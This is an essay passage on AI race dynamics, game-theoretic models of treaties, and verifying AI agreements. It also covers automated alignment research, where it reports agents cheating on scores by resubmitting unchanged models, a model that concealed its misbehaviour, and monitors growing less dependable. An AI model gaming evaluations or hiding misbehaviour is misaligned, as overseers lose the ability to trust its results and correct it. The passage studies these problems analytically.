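But the margin may be smaller than it looks, because 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. A gain of 4 per cent a point for the first eight points and 14 per cent for the last eight would also give a total of about fourfold, and would put the latest models close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and note that the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to AI coding inside the company grew a hundredfold in six months. But they also point to shortages of computing power and data, and to the chance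 that AI will get better at improving benchmark scores without getting better at research that calls for judgement.

If acceleration did begin, several generations of models might arrive in the time that one takes now, leaving less time to put safeguards in place for each. Rivals would find it hard to stop, because the first to pause might fall generations behind within months. A single developer could switch off its automated researchers between generations and run its tests, but only if it noticed the acceleration in time and wanted to stop, which Jones's planner might not. Still, the difficulty of speed depends more on developers' haste than the other difficulties considered here do.

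### Safety research can speed up too

Automation could also help safety research keep pace. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving way to a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read published research, proposed training methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared the results.

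Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. They used several benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. They also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

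Anthropic, where much of the work took place, reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had not been given and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for seven of the failures. On deception, their proposals closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 85 per cent for the agents.

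This comparison is biased in the agents' favor. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher cost $150, so a developer could afford to let agents try many ideas and have people refine the best ones.

In a harder experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This supports the hope that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch index, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Earlier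 in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the related problem of using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

This shows that some alignment failures can be fixed with fairly modest resources. A single developer with ten extra years could probably eliminate many of them. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that researchers can already measure. They acknowledge that agents can't work on a failure so new or rare that it has no benchmark. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. They therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

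Better benchmark scores would also be weak evidence about a model that recognised the benchmarks. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of being evaluated. This removes one way of getting a misleadingly good score, but it does not help when testers fail to detect the awareness.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because misbehaviour by Opus 4.8 still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but it says this might not be true of future models. The developer would then lose one way to detect misbehaviour, both in the agents doing its safety research and in the models those agents were trying to correct.

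### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Benchmarks, tests and monitors improve through trial and error, which works only if people can try again after an error. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. After such a loss, people might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to use the lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a space probe depends on this point.

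Most mistakes with AI are less final. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. People usually respond to the worry about irreversible mistakes by saying that smaller ones will come first and serve as warnings.

How much protection this offers depends on how many minor failures the developer notices. Suppose a flaw causes 100 minor failures for every disaster, in random order, and the developer stops to repair the flaw as soon as it notices a failure. If it notices every one, the chance that the disaster comes first is 1 in 101. If it notices only five in every hundred, the chance is 1 in 6. And if the system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage, there are no minor failures to notice.

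So far, minor failures have been easy to find. Sol cheated openly and sometimes tried to conceal its misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because if OpenAI could detect these tendencies, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI, which monitored its internal use of the model extensively, told METR about incidents, and did not train the model to make its chain of thought look better. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

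METR also wrote that it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning makes both bad and good behaviour grounds for concern, but evidence could still disprove it, because it depends on how well the monitors work, which developers can test separately. They can instruct a model to misbehave and count how often the monitors catch it. If the monitors do as well as before and find fewer failures in ordinary use, the drop is reassuring.

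OpenAI ran tests of roughly this kind on Astra, and the results suggested that its monitors had become less dependable, so Astra's lower number of flags is less reassuring.

A developer with no rivals could keep the older model in use until its monitors had caught up with the newer one. It could also stop for every warning, while a developer in a race might explain some away. Small failures are therefore more useful without rivalry, which is a good reason to expect a single careful project to be safer.

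But a single developer still could not undo a disaster. It also could not be sure that the failures of weaker systems resemble those of a system able to overpower the people running it. Years of catching and correcting failures would give the developer some confidence, especially if it could predict how each new generation would fail from the failures of the previous one, but would not guarantee a warning before the disaster.

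## How the level of danger decides which game is played

A developer who loses control of a superintelligent system will probably suffer along with everyone else. Rivals who understand this have a selfish reason to hold back, which may outweigh the temptation to race if the danger is great enough. Several researchers have tried to calculate how great the danger would have to be.

### One probability, two games

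The simplest calculation comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by someone who teaches philosophy. It responds to people who think a treaty against building superintelligence is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, had argued that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. A state that kept to the treaty would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

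Suppose two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligence. The side that wins the race gets W if it keeps control of its system, and the loser gets −W. There is a chance q that the winner loses control, in which case both sides get D, a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the first system can defeat or prevent any later one. If neither builds, both get 0.

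The other three payoffs are averages weighted by probability:

- A side that builds alone gets (1 − q)W + qD.
- A side that holds back while the other builds gets −(1 − q)W + qD.
- If both build, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each gets qD.

A side that is sure its rival will hold back should build only if (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, where |D| is the size of D without its minus sign. Rearranging gives

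q < W / (W + |D|)

Below this threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma because building is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both sides would prefer that neither built than that both did. Above it, the game is a stag hunt because building is the better choice only if the rival also builds.

If winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The payoffs at a 5 per cent risk of losing control are:

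| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| A builds | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

A gets 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 by building alone, so it has something to gain by breaking a treaty. At a 20 per cent risk it does not:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| A builds | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.80 |

Ash's 50 per cent threshold is therefore correct only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

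Nobody has measured this ratio, and it may differ from person to person. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing has an enormous personal stake in getting it soon. The author replied that heads of AI companies might think this way but heads of government probably don't. If so, a president and a chief executive could agree about the risk and still be in different games.

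How bad it is to lose does not affect the threshold, but it can matter when the risk is very low. If losing is only half as bad as winning is good, two sides that race come out ahead on average as long as the risk is below about 2.7 per cent. They would then be in deadlock, and neither would want a treaty.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Crossing the threshold does not make restraint safe. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. If B does, A is better off by q|D| − (1 − q)W for having held back too. If B builds, A is worse off by (1 − q)W. Holding back is therefore the better choice when

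p > (1 − q)W / (q|D|)

With W at 1 and D at −9, the trust that A needs falls quickly as the danger rises:

| Risk of losing control | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

A government that is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back should still build if the risk is 12 per cent. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chance that it holds back at one half, should itself hold back only if the risk is above about 18 per cent.

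Ash's worry about falling behind affects how much trust A needs. If falling behind means a loss of 3 instead of 1, the threshold stays at 10 per cent, but the trust A needs at a 20 per cent risk rises from 44 to 62 per cent. Fear of losing can make the good equilibrium much harder to reach, but it cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the belief among advocates of racing that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over even a nuclear-armed state. If that is true, a rival may attack the project before it is finished. An uncontrolled system would also threaten the state that built it, and a controlled one would give its few operators enough power to overthrow their own democracy. They conclude that anyone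 who accepts this reason for racing should prefer that nobody raced.

In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The other two payoffs appear to be the wrong way round, because as printed they make cooperation the better choice whatever the other side does, which contradicts the text. If they are swapped, a side that cooperates alone gets 0 and one that defects alone gets 2, so cooperating is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. This fits Katzke and Futerman's view that a treaty could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. But that figure comes from invented payoffs, and a state that thought the danger was just above the threshold would need much more assurance.

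They also give an example in which a rational state builds anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so building is the smaller risk. If a treaty could bring the 20 per cent below 10, the United States would do better to wait.

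### If the alternative is a slower race

Holding back might only mean building AGI more carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which later modellers treat as the origin of this work, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined teams that each decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winning team was. They found that more teams and more hostility between them could increase the danger. Better information about one another's abilities could also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that cutting corners could put it ahead.

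Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated speed. One country is certain to reach AGI first and gets a benefit A, while the other gets a smaller benefit, B. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates still wins with probability x, less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

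(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a stag hunt if c is the larger. With A at 10, B at 4 and x at 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 before the cost. A country would do it if c were 1 but not if c were 2. It would accelerate in both cases if its rival were already doing so, because it would have to pay c anyway.

They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until then. Suppose c is 2, so that careful development is better by 0.8 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary earnings first. A country choosing one speed for the whole race would accelerate if this earned it more than 0.8/9, or about 0.09, extra per round. So a country may hurry to earn more from ordinary AI, even though it thinks AGI is too dangerous to hurry.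 The threat of retaliation can prevent this while AGI is distant, if each country would respond to a defection by accelerating permanently and both earn more when both are careful than when both hurry.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead of the other. In their paper, a preprint with Aguirre among its authors, each state can race, accepting a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system as safe as possible. They measure the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Their formulas give the following results for two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and a small lead counts for a lot:

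| Cost of catastrophe | What is stable | Name of this "world" |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race, or both pause | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Safe harmony |

If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefit, the lower boundary drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect.

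A fourth world, subversion, can appear when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 95 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader does best to pause, even if catastrophe is no worse than losing. But if the leader pauses, the other state can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent by racing, and it will race unless the cost of catastrophe is above about 3.9. A treaty between unequal states would therefore have to offer more to the weaker one, because it has less to lose by racing.

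A mutual pause is easier to reach in this model than in the first. With a 15 per cent risk, the prisoner's dilemma ends in the first model only if catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times for evenly matched states in this model. This is partly because two states that pause in this model still expect one of them to win safely later, so they give up less. A permanent ban requires a greater sacrifice than a delay for more testing, so a greater danger is needed to justify it.

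Pausing also reduces the danger somewhat here even if the rival races, because the careful state may still win. So once the cost is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. In the first model, holding back while the rival builds does not reduce the danger.

### When a rival is already racing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that a worse catastrophe would not deter anyone, because the country that comes second suffers from it as much as the country that caused it.

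Suppose two sides can deploy AGI, which is worth 100 to whichever deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10. It has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and if it is not, both sides lose 1,000. The side that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130, and the side that waits expects −200. Going first is better than waiting by 70, although it is worse than if neither side deployed. If each side would lose 2,000 instead, the payoffs are −330 and −400, and the difference is still 70.

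Tan calls the range of cases in which rivals deploy AGI at an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse. For deployment to avoid an expected loss, AGI must be worth at least 262.5 if the damage is 1,000, and at least 512.5 if the damage is 2,000. But in either case, a side that fears being second will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5.

The arithmetic is consistent with the stag hunt above. At a 20 per cent risk, if the rival builds, A gets −1.80 by building and −2.60 by holding back, so building is better by 0.80. If D were −90 instead of −9, the payoffs would be −18 and −18.8, and building would still be better by 0.80. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters to someone who thinks the rival might hold back, but not to someone who is sure the rival will build.

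Tan recognises this difference. He says that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while he describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. They therefore disagree mostly about whether the two sides can still stop together. Tan's claim that smaller disasters would not slow the race also depends on each side expecting the other to accelerate. An accident that frightened both governments could change those expectations, and his calculation would no longer apply.

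### When racing suits the racers

In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, developers mostly copy whoever is doing well. An unsafe developer works faster than a safe one but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If a large prize is within reach and unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

| Risk of disaster | What is better for the developers as a group | What spreads by imitation |
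|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Because it works faster, an unsafe group produces 1.5 times as much as a safe one when nothing goes wrong, so it comes out ahead on average as long as its chance of disaster is below 33 per cent.

The upper boundary is so high because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Ignoring the small sums earned along the way, a safe developer facing another safe one would gain nothing by becoming unsafe once the risk was above about 67 per cent. The game is then a stag hunt, but until the risk reaches 78 per cent, developers who learn by imitation still drift towards the worse equilibrium, in which all of them are unsafe.

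Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle band of risk. Below it, rules would slow down useful work, and above it, developers would choose safety anyway. The conclusion is the same if the developers share the damage from a disaster. But if the damage also reaches people outside the race, as it would after a loss of control, regulation could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

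### Racing and pacing over time

A race between real companies lasts for years, and each can speed up or slow down in response to the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this kind of race. It follows a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down so that safety research can catch up.

In the model, each of two firms can improve its AI at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research raises a threshold at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Both firms are safe while their systems are at or below the threshold. If either system is above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means staying level with the threshold by developing at speed g.

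A firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate, β. Suppose α is 40 per cent a year, β is 30 per cent and g is one half. If both firms race, their profits grow by 40 − 30 = 10 per cent a year. If both pace, their profits grow by g times as much, or 5 per cent. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points, or (1 − g)(α − β), but removes the danger.

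Suppose the yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard, is the same however far the firms are above the threshold. Joint pacing is then at least as good for them as joint racing when

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

which is 5 per cent a year in this example. If the firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times their current yearly profit. Racing with a 10 per cent hazard is worth 1/(0.15 + 0.10 − 0.10), or about 6.7 times. With a 2 per cent hazard it is worth about 14.3 times, so both firms would rather race.

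Pacing alone costs more, because the rival keeps the ground that the slower firm gives up. The firm then loses (1 − g)α, which is 20 points of growth instead of 5. A firm will therefore slow down against a rival that always races only if the hazard is above 20 per cent. This gives three regions:

| Yearly hazard | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 20% | Racing or pacing |
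| Above 20% | Only pacing |

The middle region of danger resembles a stag hunt. In the lowest region, the firms are in deadlock because both earn more by racing. Because each firm can respond at once if the other speeds up, the model has no region in which both would earn more by pacing but can't sustain it. Such a region appears if the firms can hide their progress.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster, and they note that firms that also cared about wider losses would pace more readily. At a 4 per cent yearly risk of disaster, two firms that counted only their own profits would both still prefer to race, even if the disaster would also harm millions of other people, so the public would need regulation.

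The three regions also assume that the firms start level with each other and with safety. If they are already far above the threshold, they may race even when pacing would otherwise be an equilibrium, because pacing would require a long stop during which they would still be in danger.

### Does faster safety research end the race?

Players lose less by pacing when safety research is faster, so racing should become less attractive. If the hazard is constant, fast enough research can stop racing from being an equilibrium. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one boundary from 5 to 1 per cent and the other from 20 to 4 per cent. Both approach zero as g approaches 1.

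Fudenberg and Koh find that this is no longer true if the hazard rises in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety. When safety research is almost as fast as development, a racing firm gains little on its rival, but it also gets ahead of safety very slowly, so the danger builds up slowly. With the growth and discount rates above, racing remains an equilibrium however close g is to 1 if each year's worth of development beyond the threshold adds less than 2 percentage points to the yearly hazard.

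Even then, faster safety research favours pacing, and two firms that race run much less risk each year. But a laboratory that funds safety research hoping its rivals will then slow down may be disappointed, because each rival may also need some assurance that the others will slow down.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The firms in this model always know where safety ends. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested in the laboratory what happens when people don't know the point at which disaster begins. Groups of ten people contributed chips to a common pool, and everyone in the group lost money if the pool was too small.

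When people knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss, most groups avoided it, even if they were unsure how large it would be. When the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed and the loss became almost certain.

Suppose, for example, that each person in a group of ten loses €15 if the group falls short, and a chip costs €1. If the group is known to need 150 chips and has 149, the next contributor spends €1 to save €15. But if the number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 200, another chip has only about a 1 per cent chance of making the difference, so it is worth 15 cents to the contributor and €1.50 to the group. Each person then does better by keeping the chip, although the group would do better if everyone gave, so uncertainty about the threshold has turned a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

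In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded when uncertainty about where the danger begins was small. This suggests that research narrowing down where AI becomes dangerous could help rivals cooperate, even if it does not make any system safer. Research on how bad a disaster would be might help less, since groups coped fairly well with uncertainty about that.

The comparison with AI is loose. The participants risked small sums, and a fixed number of chips was certain to prevent the loss. AI may have no sharp threshold, in which case every step might add a little danger and rivals would have no definite limit to coordinate on.

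### Danger as the players see it

These calculations use the actual risk, but governments and companies act on what they believe the risk to be. Suppose the true risk in the first model is 20 per cent. A believes this, but B thinks it is 5 per cent. B will build no matter what A does. If A expects this, it will build too, and each gets −1.80 on average when both could have had 0. A single player who underestimates the danger is enough to start the race. B needs better evidence of the risk, and trust would not help because A already predicts correctly what B will do.

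Both sides may also race even when each believes the true figure. If A and B each think the other's estimate is 5 per cent, each expects the other to build and so builds too. This is why Abraham and colleagues insist on common knowledge of the risks, meaning each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Briefing each government privately would not provide this, but a joint investigation might.

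When each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival, each has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". In his model, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, so a developer that puts its own chance of deploying AGI safely at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent gains an extra 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 by going first. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who fear a catastrophe most may be in the greatest hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of leading AI companies.

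The first model gives a similar result, although in that model the saviour's motive depends on expecting the rival to build. Suppose each side puts its own risk of losing control at 15 per cent and the other's at 30. The game is still a stag hunt, but each side must be about 74 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. If each accepted that its own risk was also 30 per cent, it would need to be only 26 per cent sure. At most one side can be right that it is the safer one, so an outside assessment that both trusted could make a treaty easier to reach, even if it only raised their estimates of their own risk.

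According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at exactly 10 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from these estimates which game the companies are in, especially since nobody knows how their leaders would weigh catastrophe against winning.

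Roussel and colleagues argue that rising fear of losing control is making a pause more plausible. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year, and the new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence shows that more people take the danger seriously, but not how much any government would give up to avoid it. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that the perceived prize may be rising too.

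Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that the coordination problem is as hard as people assume. *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) compares developers to people standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but if one of them runs, the ice may break under everyone. A person who understands this has a selfish reason to walk. Her earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), lists tempting technologies that people have largely left alone, such as human cloning.

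If Grace is right, much of what looks like a social dilemma is a mistake about how dangerous the technology is, and persuading developers of the danger would achieve much of what a treaty would. Her argument is strongest where the danger is high, because each developer then needs little trust in the others. In the first model, a developer who believes the risk is 50 per cent has reason to hold back if it is just 11 per cent sure that its rival will too. At a believed risk of 12 per cent, it must be 81 per cent sure, so persuading it of the danger is not enough unless it also has strong grounds to trust its rival.

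## Technical properties that make agreements hard to keep

Suppose Anna and Ben extend their pact to cover all Sunday baking, including wedding cakes made behind closed blinds. Anna can no longer tell from the street whether Ben is keeping his word. She could ask to inspect his kitchen, but she would also see his recipes, so he might refuse even if he has never baked on a Sunday.

AGI has several properties that make it hard for rival developers to trust each other to keep an agreement. A single developer could ignore these properties, as could rivals who already trusted each other completely, so the problem is not intrinsic to the technology in the sense defined earlier, but it does depend on how the technology works. Similarly, ovens work just as well when nobody can see them, so a baker could secretly break an agreement with a competitor.

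### Telling civilian uses from military ones

Governments that agree to limit a weapon usually want to keep the civilian technology it resembles. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two properties of a technology affect whether they can do both. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production lines, operate in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the rest of the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and this closer inspection reveals more secrets if integration is high.

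| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible if inspections reveal little |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone", and states failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons. Even a harmless net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a device for capturing satellites.

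Nuclear reactors can also hide a weapons programme, but states have let inspectors into them because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory covers only one influence on arms control, and they do not claim that technology determines the outcome. They also rated the technologies already knowing which agreements had succeeded, so hindsight may have made the pattern look neater than it was.

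A chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) puts AI in the dead zone. A program that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army, and converting it may take only hours. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how researchers at a small drug company used AI to search for poisons. Within a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A visitor would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

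AI can also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship run by AI needs no cabins for a crew, so it can look more like a cargo ship.

But governments can make military and civilian versions of a technology easier to tell apart, even when the underlying technology is similar. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos at remote sites, while the space rockets still stood above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could similarly give military AI separate hardware or a technical watermark.

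One weakness of the comparison is that missiles disguised as space rockets would have been easier to destroy, because they would have lacked the protection of a silo. A state could hide a military AI system by leaving out the watermark without losing anything.

If the main danger is loss of control, the distinction between civilian and military uses matters less, because a civilian AGI could escape control as easily as a military one. An agreement would have to limit both. Distinguishability would still be a problem, because inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was training a more powerful model or doing permitted work, such as running an existing model for customers, and the same chips can do either.

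### What inspectors learn besides the truth about cheating

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own state win a war.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Suppose arming costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success this year, and that success is worth 40 more to the cheat than being punished. Before counting the loss of the agreement, cheating is worth 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 on average. The agreement is worth 10 to the cheat, which loses it if the arming succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if the other state detects a failed attempt. If the chance of detecting a failed attempt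 is d, the expected loss is

10 × (0.2 + 0.8d)

This is greater than 7 only if d is above 62.5 per cent, so the agreement needs inspectors if spies and satellites would detect just 30 per cent of attempts.

Now suppose that any inspection that detected more than half of all attempts would also reveal weaknesses in the inspected state's defences. The other state might then gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Any inspection thorough enough to sustain the agreement would be too dangerous, so the two states would go on arming although both would prefer a deal. If inspections became dangerous only at 80 per cent detection, any detection rate between 62.5 and 80 per cent would work.

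Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspectors would report the cheating at once, and the other state could respond just as it would have done without a deal. So a huge first-mover advantage from AGI would not by itself rule out an agreement, although it would require better inspections. The conclusion may be less reliable if the agreement requires states to halt their AI research for years, because a state that had done so might take longer to respond than one that had never signed.

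One of their historical cases, Iraq, shows how much damage the trade-off can do. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence could not substitute for these inspections, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

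Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The great powers did limit the construction of large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could observe from outside. The superpowers accepted inspections in a few cases where they thought inspections carried little risk, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. An earlier round of talks had failed because the risk seemed too great.

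These rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off has mattered a great deal. Political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Two states may therefore reach an agreement that they could not have reached a year earlier, even though their weapons have not changed.

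### Inspecting data centres and models

Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear agreements. A ban on producing the material for bombs would require inspections of a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. An agreement that let states produce the material but not make it into weapons would require inspectors to search many military bases for a small activity that is quick and easy to hide. The second agreement would need more intrusive inspections and so would face a more severe trade-off.

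Training a leading AI model is more like producing the material for a weapon, because it takes a large data centre, a great deal of electricity and usually months of work. Using the finished model is more like making the weapon, because it can happen in many places at once and outsiders can see little of it. An agreement to limit training should therefore be easier to verify than one that limits what people do with trained models.

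Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. Inspectors would need information from inside to determine that. Vaynman and Volpe expect effective checks to require access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the model, which a rival could use to catch up or to find military weaknesses. The building may also hold data belonging to banks, hospitals and the army.

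Inspectors might not need all this if an agreement limited only the total computing used to train one model. A meter on the chips could report the total without revealing what they computed. Both sides would have to trust the meter, and the chips' owner would have to be unable to disguise one large training run as several small ones. If engineers could solve these problems, the trade-off would be milder, and two governments might be able to agree even if they distrusted each other as much as before.

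A model's weights are harder to inspect than missiles. An inspector can count missiles without making them less useful to their owner, but an inspector who receives a copy of the weights has the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar point about cyber weapons. These are useful mainly because they are secret, so a state weakens them by listing them for inspectors.

A state can show that it has destroyed a missile by blowing it up in front of witnesses, but deleting a model in front of witnesses doesn't show that it is gone, because other copies may exist. An agreement not to train a dangerous model is therefore likely to be easier to verify than an agreement to give one up after training it. If governments wait until AGI exists to negotiate, the easier agreement may no longer be available.

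The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a popular model for AI governance. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that it mostly monitors regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything so invasive. The inspections the superpowers accepted under the INF Treaty covered a narrow class of missiles. AI inspections would have to include the United States and China, and cover a technology that both use throughout their economies.

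### How long a rival can hide its progress

Even reliable inspectors may discover a violation late. In the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, each firm immediately sees when the other speeds up.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that outsiders can't see a firm's new model until the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can therefore race in secret while its rival continues to pace. When the rival finds out, it races too, but it never catches up because both firms are then moving at the maximum speed. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that cheats for a year gains a permanent lead equal to half a year of racing.

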